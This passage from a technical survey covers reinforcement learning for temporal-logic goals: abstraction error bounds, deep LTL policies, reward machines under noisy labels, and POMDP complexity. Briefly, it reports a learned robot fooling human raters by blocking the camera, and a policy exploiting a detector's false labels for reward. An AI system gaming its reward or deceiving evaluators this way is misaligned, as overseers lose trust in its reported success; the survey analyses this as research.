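The bound grows with T because it includes a new error for every step and no reduction of earlier errors. It is infinite for an infinite horizon, whatever the cell size. Lavaei and colleagues cite work by Tkachev and Abate (2011) that extends such grids to infinite horizons, but only under what they call strong assumptions about the dynamics.

A run that has ended, by reaching the target or falling down the stairs, adds no further error, so T can be replaced by the average length of a run under the policy that keeps runs going longest. If this average is 50 steps, the bound is 50 · δ · H, even for a goal without a deadline. The user has to know this average, much as the user of ω-PAC has to know the recurrence time.

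Another is that nearby runs draw together. In the heated room, two runs with the same heater settings and the same noise come at least 2.35 per cent closer at each step. Rounding to a grid of width 0.01 pushes them apart by at most 0.01 per step, so they never differ by more than 0.01/0.0235, or 0.43 degrees. A controller that keeps the grid version 0.43 degrees inside the limits therefore keeps the real room inside them. *Maximizing Reach-Avoid Probabilities for Linear Stochastic Systems via Control Architectures* (2026) also uses a margin to absorb grid errors. It tightens the constraints so that if a run from the centre of a cell meets the tightened constraints, runs from anywhere in the cell meet the original ones.

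The survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) compares the two kinds of bound. The Lipschitz bound grows to infinity as the noise disappears, because two nearly identical positions then lead to next-state distributions that hardly overlap. A bound based on runs drawing together does not have this problem, so it can be much better for a machine with little noise, provided the machine's runs do draw together.

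No grid can help if no controller can achieve the goal. Normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so a large enough disturbance eventually pushes the room out of range, and the probability of staying between 19 and 21 degrees forever is 0 under every controller. A positive guarantee for "always" requires noise with a known limit, or a region that the noise cannot push the system out of.

### All of LTL without a grid

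Kazemi and Soudjani avoid the grid and handle every LTL goal. They use the random endings from the previous section, where each visit to an accepting state ends the run successfully with probability 1 − λ. In a finite MDP, some λ below 1 is always close enough to 1, but in an MDP with infinitely many states there may be no such λ.

Suppose the robot's battery has no maximum charge, the robot can charge only before it sets out, and each delivery uses one unit. Every policy then makes finitely many deliveries, so "visit the depot infinitely often" has satisfaction probability 0. But for any λ below 1, the robot can charge enough that a random ending almost certainly comes before the battery runs out. The best value under the random endings is therefore 1 for every such λ, so raising λ does not help detect the error.

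Kazemi and Soudjani exclude such cases by assuming that, for some number τ, runs that visit accepting states only finitely often make fewer than τ such visits on average under every policy. The random endings then overstate the best satisfaction probability by at most (1 − λ) · τ. If τ is 1,000, keeping this bound to 0.01 requires 1 − λ to be at most one in 100,000. They point out that calculating τ requires the transition probabilities, which are unknown.

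Their own example of a system that violates the assumption is milder than the battery example. Applied to the robot, it has the floor give way on the nth lap with probability 1/n, starting from the second lap. The robot falls with probability 1, but the average number of laps is infinite. The value under random endings still converges to the correct answer of 0, but more slowly. Raising λ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the error by a factor of six or seven instead of ten.

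They also train on the negated goal to get a lower bound without knowing τ. Random endings never understate the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often, so if a policy violates its goal with probability 0.05 by this measure, it satisfies the goal with probability at least 0.95. This works only if the automaton for the negated goal makes no guesses, because a policy could otherwise hide its violations by guessing wrongly.

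They tested this on a cart that must reach a target region while keeping a pole within 12 degrees of upright and staying on its track. Direct training failed to converge in 24 hours. Starting with an enlarged target region and then shrinking it took 44 minutes and gave a lower bound of 0.9526. The cart dropped the pole or left the track in 1.03 per cent of 50,000 simulated runs.

These figures cannot apply to the goal as written. The noise on the pole is normally distributed, so the pole eventually falls with probability 1 under every policy. The true probability of satisfying "always upright" is therefore 0. The training episodes lasted 500 steps, and the lower bound can only describe runs of limited length.

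### When merged states mislead the planner

A small set of abstract states, designed by an engineer or learned by a network from camera images, can replace a uniform grid. Either kind of set can merge states that behave very differently. For example, the two ends of a corridor may look the same to the robot's camera, even though the depot lies behind a door at the east end.

| Real state | *push* | *step* |
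|---|---|---|
| west end | west end | east end |
| east end | depot | west end |
| depot | depot | depot |

The abstraction merges both ends into one state, "corridor". A learner that samples the two ends equally often finds that *push* leads to the depot half the time. In the abstract model, a robot that always pushes therefore reaches the depot with probability 1. The real robot starts at the west end and pushes against a wall forever, so its satisfaction probability is 0. More data would make the estimate of one half more precise without correcting this error.

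The abstract model lacks the Markov property, which requires that the next state depend only on the current state and action. After a failed push in the corridor, another push always fails, but a step followed by a push always works. An engineer can look for this fault by checking whether earlier actions help predict what happens next. Memory can also repair it, since an agent that keeps track of its past actions can follow the sequence *push*, *step*, *push*, which reaches the depot from either end.

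Merging states is safe if they have the same labels and, for each action, the same probability of moving to each group of merged states. This condition is called probabilistic bisimulation, and a fine grid satisfies it approximately.

A grid turns a continuous system into a finite MDP only approximately, and this affects learning. Lavaei and colleagues give the learner only the current cell and apply the standard convergence theorem for Q-learning in finite MDPs. But the real system continues from its exact position rather than from the cell's representative point, so the sequence of cells is not exactly Markov and the theorem does not directly apply. The Lipschitz constant keeps the discrepancy small at each step. A simulator that restarted from the representative point before each step would remove it.

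### Learned models with a measured error

*Distillation* here means turning a trained policy into a simpler one that a verification tool can analyse. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) does this by learning a discrete model along with the simpler policy. An encoder maps each real state to a discrete one. Training pushes the model to reconstruct the next real state, the reward and the action, and to keep its predicted discrete state close to the one the encoder assigns to the actual next state.

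A guarantee depends on that last gap. Suppose the encoder never merges states with different labels, and let ℓ be the average difference per step between the model's predictions and the true probabilities along runs of the policy. Then the policy's satisfaction probability over T steps in the model is within T · ℓ of the true one. This resembles the grid bound, but ℓ is measured rather than derived from a worst case over all states.

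Measuring ℓ directly is hard because the learner sees only one outcome from each real state, but an upper bound is easier to measure. The bound is the average, over samples, of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the discrete state that actually followed. In the corridor, *push* scores one half, so the bad merge shows up as a high score. A low score shows that the model is accurate, but a high score doesn't prove that it is wrong, because a perfect model of a fair coin also scores one half.

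For T = 100 and a total error of 0.05, the score and its sampling margin must add up to at most 0.0005. If each is 0.00025, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 24 million independent samples for 95 per cent confidence. The number of samples does not depend on the dimension, unlike the number of grid cells, which was 4.1 × 10^15 in four dimensions.

This approach requires less because its guarantee is narrower. The measurement covers only states that the tested policy visits, so the model may be badly wrong elsewhere, and a planner that uses the model to find a better policy has to repeat the measurement under the new policy. The result certifies how well the tested policy performs but does not show whether a much better one exists. The bound also depends on T, so any positive ℓ makes it useless for an infinite horizon unless the runs end.

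### Deep learning with the automaton attached

Most recent systems skip the abstraction and train a network on raw observations. Lavaei and colleagues did this for a seven-dimensional model of a car that has to avoid an obstacle, using deep deterministic policy gradient, a method for continuous actions. Each step of the model lasts a thousandth of a second, so a car at 17 metres per second takes about 3,000 steps to cover the 50-metre road, and a useful grid for that many steps is infeasible. They show 100 simulated runs of the learned controller, but their convergence theorem does not cover that controller.

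Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, train a single policy that can attempt goals it has never seen. Training uses random sequences of tasks, each consisting of labels to reach and labels to avoid. The policy receives a reward of 1 for completing a sequence and −1 for a violation. Given a new LTL goal, the system does the following:

1. It translates the goal into a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton and searches it for paths to accepting cycles.
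2. It turns each path into a sequence of labels to reach and avoid.
3. It picks the sequence with the highest learned value and follows it until the automaton changes state, then chooses again.

The automaton remains finite and exact as long as the labels are correct. An accepting cycle in it specifies which labels the agent should produce and in what order. The cycle is not an end component of the product, so it does not show that the environment allows this sequence.

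In the original tests, DeepLTL completed six complex finite-horizon tasks in 90 to 98 per cent of runs in ZoneEnv, where a robot with distance sensors moves between randomly placed coloured zones. In LetterWorld, a grid of 49 cells, it succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of runs. For goals such as "visit blue and green infinitely often", Jackermeier and Abate report averages of 4.16 and 1.71 completed rounds per episode on two ZoneEnv tasks. Completing a few rounds is evidence of competence, but it is weak evidence about the probability of continuing forever.

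The paper does contain a theorem, adapted from Voloshin and colleagues. If the learner discounts only visits to accepting states, and not the steps between them, the policy with the highest reward falls short of the best average satisfaction probability by at most

2 · log(1/γ) · O,

where O is the largest average number of accepting visits, over all policies, in runs that fail. This is nearly the same quantity as τ, and it raises the same difficulty. With γ = 0.99 and O = 10 the bound is 0.2. In the building where a delivery causes a fall once in a million attempts, O is about a million and the bound is about 20,000.

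Even this guarantee does not hold for the trained policy. Jackermeier and Abate discount every step to favour quick solutions, and they acknowledge that the resulting optimum may not maximise the satisfaction probability. The theorem also applies to the policy with the highest possible reward, which training a network is not guaranteed to find.

In *One Subgoal at a Time*, Guo, Işık and colleagues (2025) argue that following whole sequences works poorly when the sequences are longer than those in training. Their system, GenZ-LTL, learns to reach one set of labels at a time. It treats the labels to avoid as a constraint instead of a penalty, using a second value function to estimate the worst future violation. Guo, Işık and colleagues compared the two systems themselves, with five training seeds and 100 runs per seed.

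| Test | DeepLTL | GenZ-LTL |
|---|---|---|
| ZoneEnv, four earlier tasks: success | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| ZoneEnv, four longer tasks: success | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| LetterWorld, infinite-horizon tasks: violations | 0.04–0.09 | 0.00 |
| ZoneEnv, infinite-horizon tasks: violations | 0.13–0.39 | 0.03–0.07 |

In Guo and colleagues' LetterWorld tests, DeepLTL had success rates of 81 to 91 per cent on four tasks taken from its own paper, lower than in that paper. This may be partly because they ran every policy deterministically, and a deterministic policy can get stuck in a loop that a random action would break.

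The infinite-horizon episodes lasted ten times as long as those in training. As with the robot's repeated shifts, a small risk per episode adds up, and if that risk stays constant, a violation is certain over an infinite run. The term "hard constraint" for the labels to be avoided describes how the system trains, but the violation rates show that the trained policies sometimes break the constraint.

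Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which works on one subgoal at a time, can fail on an achievable goal because an early choice may rule out a later one. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a room that locks behind the agent. Its system looks ahead through an attention mechanism over future subgoals. It also replaces lists of acceptable label sets with short formulas, such as "a and not c" for four different sets, so that the policy can reuse what it has learned about a and c separately. The paper reports better results than earlier systems across a range of tasks, but the changes concern generalisation and add no bound on the policy's satisfaction probability. All three systems assume a correct labelling function.

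### The verdict for finite and infinite horizons

Without a finite state space, the user can still get a conditional guarantee for a goal with a deadline, but getting it can take a lot of resources. A guarantee over an infinite horizon also requires the user to know a further fact about the dynamics.

| Approach | Goal with a deadline | Infinite-horizon goal |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | conditional on H; cost exponential in the dimension | conditional on runs that end or draw together |
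| Random endings without a grid | the same assumption as for an infinite horizon | conditional on a known τ and a learner that finds the optimum |
| Learned discrete model | conditional on a measured ℓ, for the tested policy only | lost unless runs end |
| Deep learning on raw observations | lost | lost |

"Lost" in the last row refers only to guarantees from training. If the goal has a deadline, an operator can still freeze the network and estimate its success rate from fresh runs, without knowing anything about the size of the state space. Goals defined over an infinite run can't be tested this way because the run never finishes, so the operator needs a certificate that covers all future steps.

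## Propositions that are misread or hidden

Every method so far, including the deep-learning systems that work from raw observations, assumes a correct labelling function. On a real robot, the labels usually come from a detector that makes mistakes, such as a camera with an image classifier.

Suppose the goal is "eventually depot" and the depot detector gives a false positive in 1 per cent of steps, independently. A robot waits in the bay for 100 steps and never reaches the depot. The automaton records the goal as achieved after a single false detection, and the probability of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 0.63.

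With a deadline of H steps, the measured and true satisfaction probabilities differ by at most H times the detector's average error rate per step, because the verdict on a run can be wrong only if at least one label was wrong. For a deadline of 100 steps, an average of at most one error per 2,000 steps keeps the difference to 0.05 or less.

Without a deadline there is no such bound. At any fixed rate of independent false positives, the detector reports the depot infinitely often with probability 1, so a robot that never leaves the bay appears to satisfy "always eventually depot". If the stairwell detector has the same fault, it will eventually raise a false alarm with probability 1, and "always not stairwell" will appear to fail. In both cases the measured value is the same for every policy, so it can't be used to compare them.

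The error rate also depends on where the robot goes. A detector that is right on 99 per cent of test images may be wrong every time in one corner of the bay. The bound must therefore use the error rate along runs of the policy in question, which can change as the learner updates its policy.

### Acting on a wrong label and being rewarded for one

The agent uses labels to track its progress on the task, and in many systems the labels also determine its reward. A labeling mistake does much more harm when it changes the reward than when it only affects progress tracking.

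Suppose a poster in the bay always triggers the depot detector, and the goal is again "eventually depot". If a person checks the robot's real position during training and rewards it accordingly, the robot earns nothing for standing at the poster. Because the robot knows its location, it can learn that a depot label in the bay brings no reward, and can treat the label like any other imperfect sensor reading.

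If the detector gives the rewards, standing at the poster earns the reward every time, while the trip across the landing succeeds with probability 0.8 at best. The best policy for these rewards therefore goes to the poster, and its true satisfaction probability is 0. A better learning algorithm only finds the poster sooner. Any PAC or asymptotic guarantee for the algorithm still holds, but it applies to the detector's rewards and not to the intended goal.

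*Learning from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2017) describes a case of this kind in which the detector was a group of human viewers. They watched short clips of a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object, and their judgements determined its rewards. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which fooled the viewers into thinking it was grasping the object.

### A robot that cannot recognise gold

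In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) study agents that act on unreliable labels but receive true rewards during training. Their running example is a mining robot that must dig up gold and carry it to a depot. It can see its position on a grid but can't tell gold from iron pyrite. Four cells contain gold and two contain pyrite. For each cell the robot has an estimate of the probability that digging there yields gold, and for one of the pyrite cells this estimate is 0.6.

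The reward machine for this task has to record whether the robot has collected gold. Since the robot can't tell whether it has, the state of the reward machine is hidden from it. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to a partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives observations that may not determine the state. Each hidden state pairs a state of the environment with a state of the reward machine, as in the planner's product MDP, but the agent no longer knows which pair it is in.

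They also prove that the choice of detector does not affect the optimal policy. A detector computes its output from observations and actions the agent already has, so it adds no information. It can help only by making a good policy easier to learn.

If the agent can see the state of the environment, seeing the true labels would not change the optimal policy. The labels are then a function of states and actions that the agent can see, so a policy can take them into account without receiving them. The best mining policy goes straight to a cell with gold, and the agent can learn from the true rewards in training which cells those are.

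If the state is hidden, true labels can greatly increase the reward an agent earns. Li and colleagues give an example with two states that produce the same observations, in which the environment picks one state at random and stays there. One action earns a reward of 1 per step in the first state and the other action does so in the second, so an agent without labels averages 0.5 per step. If the agent sees a proposition that is true only in the first state, then from the second step on it knows the right action and earns 1 per step.

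### Three ways of tracking progress

A learner that wants to use the reward machine needs some estimate of its state. Li and colleagues compare three methods:

- *Naive* treats the detector's best guess as true and moves the reward machine accordingly.
- *Independent belief updating* (IBU) keeps a belief, meaning a probability for each state of the reward machine. At each step it updates the belief with the detector's label probabilities, as if they were independent of all earlier ones.
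- *Temporal dependency modelling* (TDM) predicts the probabilities of the reward machine's states directly from the whole history, for example with a recurrent neural network.

A method is called consistent if, with some ideal detector, it always gives the correct probabilities given the history so far. All three methods are consistent when the environment's state is visible, because an ideal detector can then identify every label with certainty, but only TDM is consistent when the state is hidden.

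Two counterexamples show why. Suppose the environment is permanently in one of two equally likely states, a proposition is true in only one of them, and the reward machine advances once the proposition has been true. Before any informative observation, the correct probability that the machine has advanced is 0.5, but Naive can only output 0 or 1.

IBU can represent a probability of 0.5, but if the next observation reveals that the proposition was false all along, the correct probability becomes 0. The reward machine has no transition back from the advanced state, so IBU can't move any probability back, and its estimate stays at 0.5 or more whatever the detector reports.

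The result for TDM is true almost by definition, since its ideal model outputs the correct probabilities. The difficulty lies in training that model, which requires histories labelled with the true reward-machine states. Each task also needs a new model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some transitions may be too rare to supply enough examples.

### Digging the same hole ten times

Independent belief updating (IBU) can fail badly, as the mining robot example shows. Suppose the robot digs repeatedly in a cell that it believes has a 0.3 probability of containing gold. IBU treats every dig as a new chance of finding gold, so after k digs the robot's belief that it has gold is 1 − 0.7^k.

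| Digs in the same cell | Belief under IBU | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

Every dig in a cell yields the same metal, so ten digs are worth no more than one. The mistake is in how IBU combines the estimates, so better calibration would not help. An estimate of 0.3 can be right on average for such cells, and combining ten such estimates can still produce a belief of 0.97.

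On a small grid, the remedy is to update the belief only the first time the robot digs in each cell. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't scale to infinite state spaces, where similar but distinct states can share a label.

### What the agents did

Li and colleagues tested the methods on the mining problem and three harder environments. In Traffic Light, an agent fetches a package and drives home, with a delayed penalty for running a red light. The agent's camera faces forwards, so it can't see the light while reversing. In Kitchen, an agent has to make sure three chores are done before it leaves a house, but it can't see which are done until it enters the kitchen. In Colour Matching, a robot car has to touch the pillar whose colour an instruction names.

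For the last three environments, they trained the detectors on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour with true labels. TDM came close to an agent with access to the true labels in all four environments. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. The other two methods produced some strange behaviour:

| Environment | Naive | IBU |
|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs up pyrite and heads for the depot | digs in the same cells repeatedly |
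| Traffic Light | reverses through the junction, even on red | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside the kitchen |

In Kitchen, each chore has a 1/3 probability of being done from the start. After ten steps outside, IBU's belief for each chore is 1 − (2/3)^10, or 0.98. Its belief that all three are done is about 0.95, while the correct probability is 1/27, or 0.04. Naive behaves well here only because it rounds 1/3 down to "not done". The same rounding causes trouble in Traffic Light, where the light is red less than half the time, so Naive assumes that reversing through the junction was legal.

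Li and colleagues attribute the wandering to the inflated belief, which they say leaves the agent with no incentive to enter the kitchen. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rewards in training were true and wandering earned nothing. A more likely cause is that a belief close to 1 in almost every episode doesn't help the policy tell a clean kitchen from a dirty one. Opening the door and doing a chore also reduce the reward by 0.05 each, so an unsuccessful attempt scores worse than staying outside. On this reading, the agent failed to learn the task rather than learning to fool a detector.

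In Colour Matching, all three methods learned good policies, but only TDM gave accurate beliefs on random runs. The detectors were least certain when the car was almost close enough to a pillar to count as touching it, and the agents avoided this uncertainty by driving closer. A policy can sometimes reduce label errors in this way if its rewards favour situations where the detectors are more certain.

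### Prob-IRM: learning the task from noisy labels

Li and colleagues leave training without true rewards to future work. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) partly addresses this with Prob-IRM, a system that learns the reward machine itself from noisy labels, along with the policy.

Each proposition has a sensor with known error rates, and Bayes' rule turns its readings into probabilities. Suppose coffee machines occupy 2 of the 108 cells in a building, and the coffee sensor is right 99 per cent of the time whether or not there is a machine. When the sensor detects a machine, the probability that one is there is only 0.65. If the robot visited every cell once, the sensor would give an average of 1.98 correct detections and 1.06 false ones.

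Prob-IRM then works as follows:

1. It records each episode as a sequence of label probabilities and draws ten definite label sequences from it.
2. A logic-based learning program searches for a small reward machine that accepts the sequences from successful episodes, rejects those from failed ones and leaves unfinished ones undecided. The program may ignore a sequence at a price, which is higher for sequences that came up often.
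3. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy that sees the environment's state and the belief over the reward machine's states, updated as in IBU. The basic reward is the increase in the belief that the task is complete, minus the increase in the belief that it has failed.
4. If the beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the real outcomes, the system learns a new reward machine.

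In steps 2 and 4, Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain when an episode has ended and whether it succeeded, for instance because a person is watching. This knowledge shapes the reward machine, but the policy's rewards are based on the belief. A false detection can therefore earn a reward, and relearning the reward machine doesn't fix the faulty sensor.

The tests used three levels of "sensor confidence", 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, where 0.8 means that a detection is right 80 per cent of the time. This is less noise than it sounds, because coffee machines occupy only 2 of the 108 cells. A confidence of 0.8 therefore requires a sensor that is right about 99.5 per cent of the time, with a false-positive rate of about 0.5 per cent per step, half the rate in the opening example. In the main tests, also, only the sensors needed for the first part of the task were noisy.

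Under these conditions, Prob-IRM performed as well as a handcrafted reward machine on two fetch-and-deliver tasks in a grid world. At every noise level, it also solved three continuous-state tasks in which the agent had to touch moving balls of different colours in a set order. An earlier system that treats labels as exact did well on most tasks without noise but much worse with it. On a task with four places to visit in order, Prob-IRM performed worse at a confidence of 0.8, which Parac and colleagues attribute to one difficult random seed.

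With all agents at a confidence of 0.8, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, began to fall at four and collapsed at five. Parac and colleagues attribute this to error-free records of success becoming exponentially rarer as sequences lengthen. If each correct detection survives the random draw in step 1 with probability 0.8, all of them survive with probability 0.51 for three places and 0.33 for five. This decline seems too gradual to explain the collapse alone, so false detections, which accumulate in longer episodes, probably contributed.

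In one test with noise on every relevant sensor, Prob-IRM did better than the correct handcrafted reward machine. False detections of coffee and of the office gradually raised the belief that the robot had already delivered the coffee. Episodes end once the belief in success or failure reaches 0.5, so many ended too early with the handcrafted machine. With the learned machine, the belief rose more slowly.

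Reading the same cell twice shows what the update leaves out. Suppose the 99 per cent coffee sensor's errors are independent from one reading to the next.

| Two readings in one cell | Belief under IBU | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| detection, then none | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| two detections | 0.88 | 0.99 |

In the first row the readings cancel, so the correct belief returns to the original 2 in 108, but IBU can't undo its earlier conclusion. In the second row IBU is too cautious, because it treats the second detection as a new chance of finding coffee instead of as confirmation.

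### RM-VLM: a vision-language model as the detector

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sensors with a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images. A language model first writes the propositions and the reward machine from a description of the task. The vision-language model then labels each image by answering questions such as "Is the drawer open?"

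The belief update uses knowledge about the environment. The reward machine includes physical preconditions, so a drawer that is still locked can't count as open. A prior also restricts which labels can occur together. For instance, in a 64-cell grid with six coloured shapes, a robot on a red object must also be on a circle or a triangle.

In an example from Parac, Ardon and colleagues, the detector reports a true proposition with probability 0.9 and a false one with probability 0.05. The belief that the robot has reached a red object rises only to 0.06 if the detector reports "red" without a shape, but to 0.84 if it reports both "red" and "circle". The Naive method would have recorded success in both cases.

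The update still treats each image as new evidence. Suppose the robot stays on an empty cell and the detector reports the same nonexistent red circle in the next image. If the prior over labels is the same before and after success, the belief rises to about 0.97, although the second image contains no new information. The prior catches errors that don't make physical sense, but a plausible error that persists leads to the same trap as digging in one hole.

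The policy's rewards come from the belief, so training needs no true rewards. Ground truth still enters in several other places:

- Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate the detector's error rates from runs with true labels.
- In the grid and manipulation tests, each question to the model comes with one example image where the proposition holds and one where it doesn't.
- The policies in the main experiments used propositions, reward machines and priors written by experts. In a separate test, the language model's own reward machines were equivalent to the experts' in 114 of 120 runs.
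- For each training run, they report the version of the policy that did best in evaluation episodes.

In the grid world, where the labels were almost perfect, RM-VLM succeeded in at least 95 per cent of episodes on all but the repeating task, where it completed as many cycles as an agent with true labels. Its success rates in a first-person 3D environment were 0.56 to 0.93. The most informative results come from a simulated robot arm, where the labels were much worse:

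| Task | Naive | IBU | Full belief update | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Close and lock both | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Put cube in drawer | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The vision-language model judged correctly whether the window was fully open in only 59 per cent of frames, while always answering "no" would have been right in 64 per cent. The full update still matched true labels on both tasks that involve opening the window. The labels for the locks were right 97 to 98 per cent of the time, and the preconditions probably allowed them to make up for the bad window labels.

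The comparison makes the full update look somewhat better than it is, because Naive and IBU used reward machines without the extra preconditions in this environment. Label errors are also not the only cause of the low score on the closing task, since a different learning algorithm reached 0.92 there with the same rewards.

Parac, Ardon and colleagues also added artificial noise to the true labels in the grid world by flipping each label at random. On a task with six objects to visit under ordering rules, the success rates were:

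| Labels flipped | Naive | IBU | Full belief update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| 2 per cent | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 5 per cent | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

With 2 per cent of labels flipped, Naive tracked the reward machine's state incorrectly in 46 per cent of episodes. The full update requires an estimate of the flip rate, but a rough one is enough at low noise. With 5 per cent of labels flipped, assuming half the true rate did no harm, but assuming twice the true rate reduced the success rate to 0.

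These tests provide little evidence about whether policies exploit detector errors. The flips were independent, so there was no place where the detector was always wrong. Most policies learned from a fixed set of recordings and couldn't search for images that fool the model. The policies that learned by acting were in the grid world, where a classifier trained on the model's labels was right on almost every frame. A harder test would let a policy search freely for rewards from a detector as poor as the window detector.

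### When the model is known but the state is not

Noisy labels turn the problem into a POMDP, where planning is generally difficult because the state is hidden. This difficulty is separate from learning, since it remains even when all transition and observation probabilities are known exactly.

A planner can keep a belief over the hidden states and update it with Bayes' rule after each observation. The belief contains everything relevant from the history, so the POMDP becomes an MDP whose states are beliefs. But there are infinitely many beliefs, so the planner can't store a value for each or traverse them as a graph.

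With a deadline, only finitely many histories matter, but two actions and three observations already give 6^10, or about 60 million, histories of ten steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that the finite-horizon problem with a hidden state is PSPACE-complete, although it takes only polynomial time when the state is visible. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones, so nobody expects a method that is fast in the worst case.

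Without a deadline, even reachability is undecidable for POMDPs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Related Stochastic Optimization Problems* that no algorithm can determine, for every POMDP, whether some policy reaches the target with probability above one half. Approximating the highest achievable probability of reaching the target is also undecidable.

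The proof, which builds on work by Condon and Lipton, uses an agent whose observations are all identical. A policy for such an agent is a list of actions. The proof constructs a POMDP in which the agent succeeds with high probability only if its list spells out, step by step, a halting computation of a given program. An algorithm for the best success probability could then be used to determine whether the program halts, which no algorithm can do for all programs.

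The environment has to catch an agent that cheats. For instance, it must check that a counter written as n repeated symbols appears next as m = n symbols, although its finite hidden state can't store n. It can compare the two blocks of symbols by tossing coins. If it picks one block with a coin toss and then tosses two coins for each symbol in that block, the later tosses all land heads with probability (4^(−n) + 4^(−m))/2. If it instead tosses one coin for each symbol in both blocks, they all land heads with probability 2^(−n−m). These probabilities are equal if n = m, and otherwise the first is at least 1.25 times the second. Both are tiny, but the agent has no deadline, so the environment can make it repeat the computation until the difference is detectable.

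The planner still has a one-sided guarantee. If some policy succeeds with probability above one half, it does so with probability above one half within some finite number of steps, so a planner that tries longer and longer deadlines will eventually find such a policy. If none exists, the search never ends. The planner can therefore prove how good a given finite-memory policy is, but in general it can't prove that no other policy is much better.

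### Restrictions that make planning possible

One restriction fixes the size of the policy's memory. In the corridor whose two ends look the same, a memoryless robot that pushes with probability x and steps with probability 1 − x reaches the depot with probability 1 for any x strictly between 0 and 1. Starting from the west end, this takes (2 − x)/(x(1 − x)) moves on average, or 6 for x = 1/2. A robot that remembers its last action needs only two moves, a step and then a push.

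For a fixed amount of memory, a policy is a finite list of probabilities like x, and its satisfaction probability is a ratio of polynomials in them. An algorithm can decide whether that ratio can exceed a threshold, though this often takes a lot of computation. The answer applies only to policies with that much memory.

Another restriction is to ask only about success with probability 1. For a reachability goal, the answer depends on which states are possible, not on how likely they are, so the planner can replace beliefs with sets of possible states. The number of these sets is finite. A building with five places has 31, and one with 30 places has about a billion.

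This isn't enough for all LTL goals. In *Revelations*, Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2025) note that the probability-1 question is undecidable for some very simple infinite-horizon goals. They restore decidability for models in which the agent is certain to learn its exact state again and again. In a strongly revealing model, every possible transition has some chance of revealing the state it leads to. Uncertainty then cannot build up forever, and the analysis again reduces to a finite MDP over sets of possible states. A weaker condition, that such revelations keep occurring with probability 1, is enough for some goals but not all.

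A radio beacon that transmits the robot's exact location with probability 0.1 after each move would make the building strongly revealing. The robot would go 50 moves without a signal only 0.5 per cent of the time. But the theorem requires the signals to be always right. If the beacon gives the wrong room even once in a million times, its signals never reveal the robot's location with certainty, and the theorem no longer applies.

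| Question, with the model known | State visible | State partly hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Best probability of reaching a target by a deadline | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Can some policy reach a target with probability 1? | polynomial time | exponential time |
| Can some policy reach it with probability above 1/2? | polynomial time | undecidable |
| Can some policy meet a fixed LTL goal with probability 1? | polynomial time | undecidable in general, decidable if strongly revealing |

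A learned model gives an interval for each probability. The result is a robust POMDP, in which the policy must do well for every model that fits the intervals. An ordinary POMDP is the special case in which each interval is a single point, so the general problem for robust POMDPs is at least as hard.

### What learning adds

Even a deadline doesn't keep the number of samples small when the state is hidden. Suppose the robot has to open a door by pressing ten buttons in the right order, choosing from four buttons each time. If it learns nothing until the tenth press, it can only try each of the 4^10 (about a million) possible codes. The number of possible codes grows exponentially with the length of the code.

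If a lamp shows after each press whether the code is right so far, the robot can find the buttons one at a time in at most 40 attempts. A lamp that is right only 60 per cent of the time still helps a great deal. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 335 attempts for each of the 40 combinations of position and button, or 13,400 in total, are enough to find the whole code with 95 per cent confidence. As the lamp's accuracy approaches 50 per cent, the number of attempts grows with the inverse square of the difference between the accuracy and 50 per cent.

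*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general condition. Different mixtures of hidden states must always lead to noticeably different observations, and α measures the difference. For the lamp, α is 0.2 at 60 per cent accuracy and 0 at 50 per cent. If α is above 0, a learner can find a near-optimal policy for a finite horizon with a number of samples polynomial in 1/α and the size of the problem. The paper calls such models "weakly revealing", but the term means something different from the condition of Belly and colleagues. The 60 per cent lamp is weakly revealing in this sense, though it never reveals the state for certain.

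The algorithm of Liu and colleagues needs only a polynomial number of samples, but it can still be slow to run because it has to solve hard planning problems. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2022) uses a similar condition and gives an algorithm that runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Under this condition, old observations soon have almost no effect on the current belief, so the learner can work with a short window of recent ones.

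These results apply to goals with a deadline. For infinite-horizon goals, the earlier impossibility theorems still apply, because an MDP with a visible state is a special case of a POMDP. A user who wants to know in advance how many samples are needed also needs a lower bound on α. The most direct way to estimate this bound is to record the true state during calibration runs, much as Parac, Ardon and colleagues estimate the error rates of their detector.

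## Opponents and dangers that cannot be searched in advance

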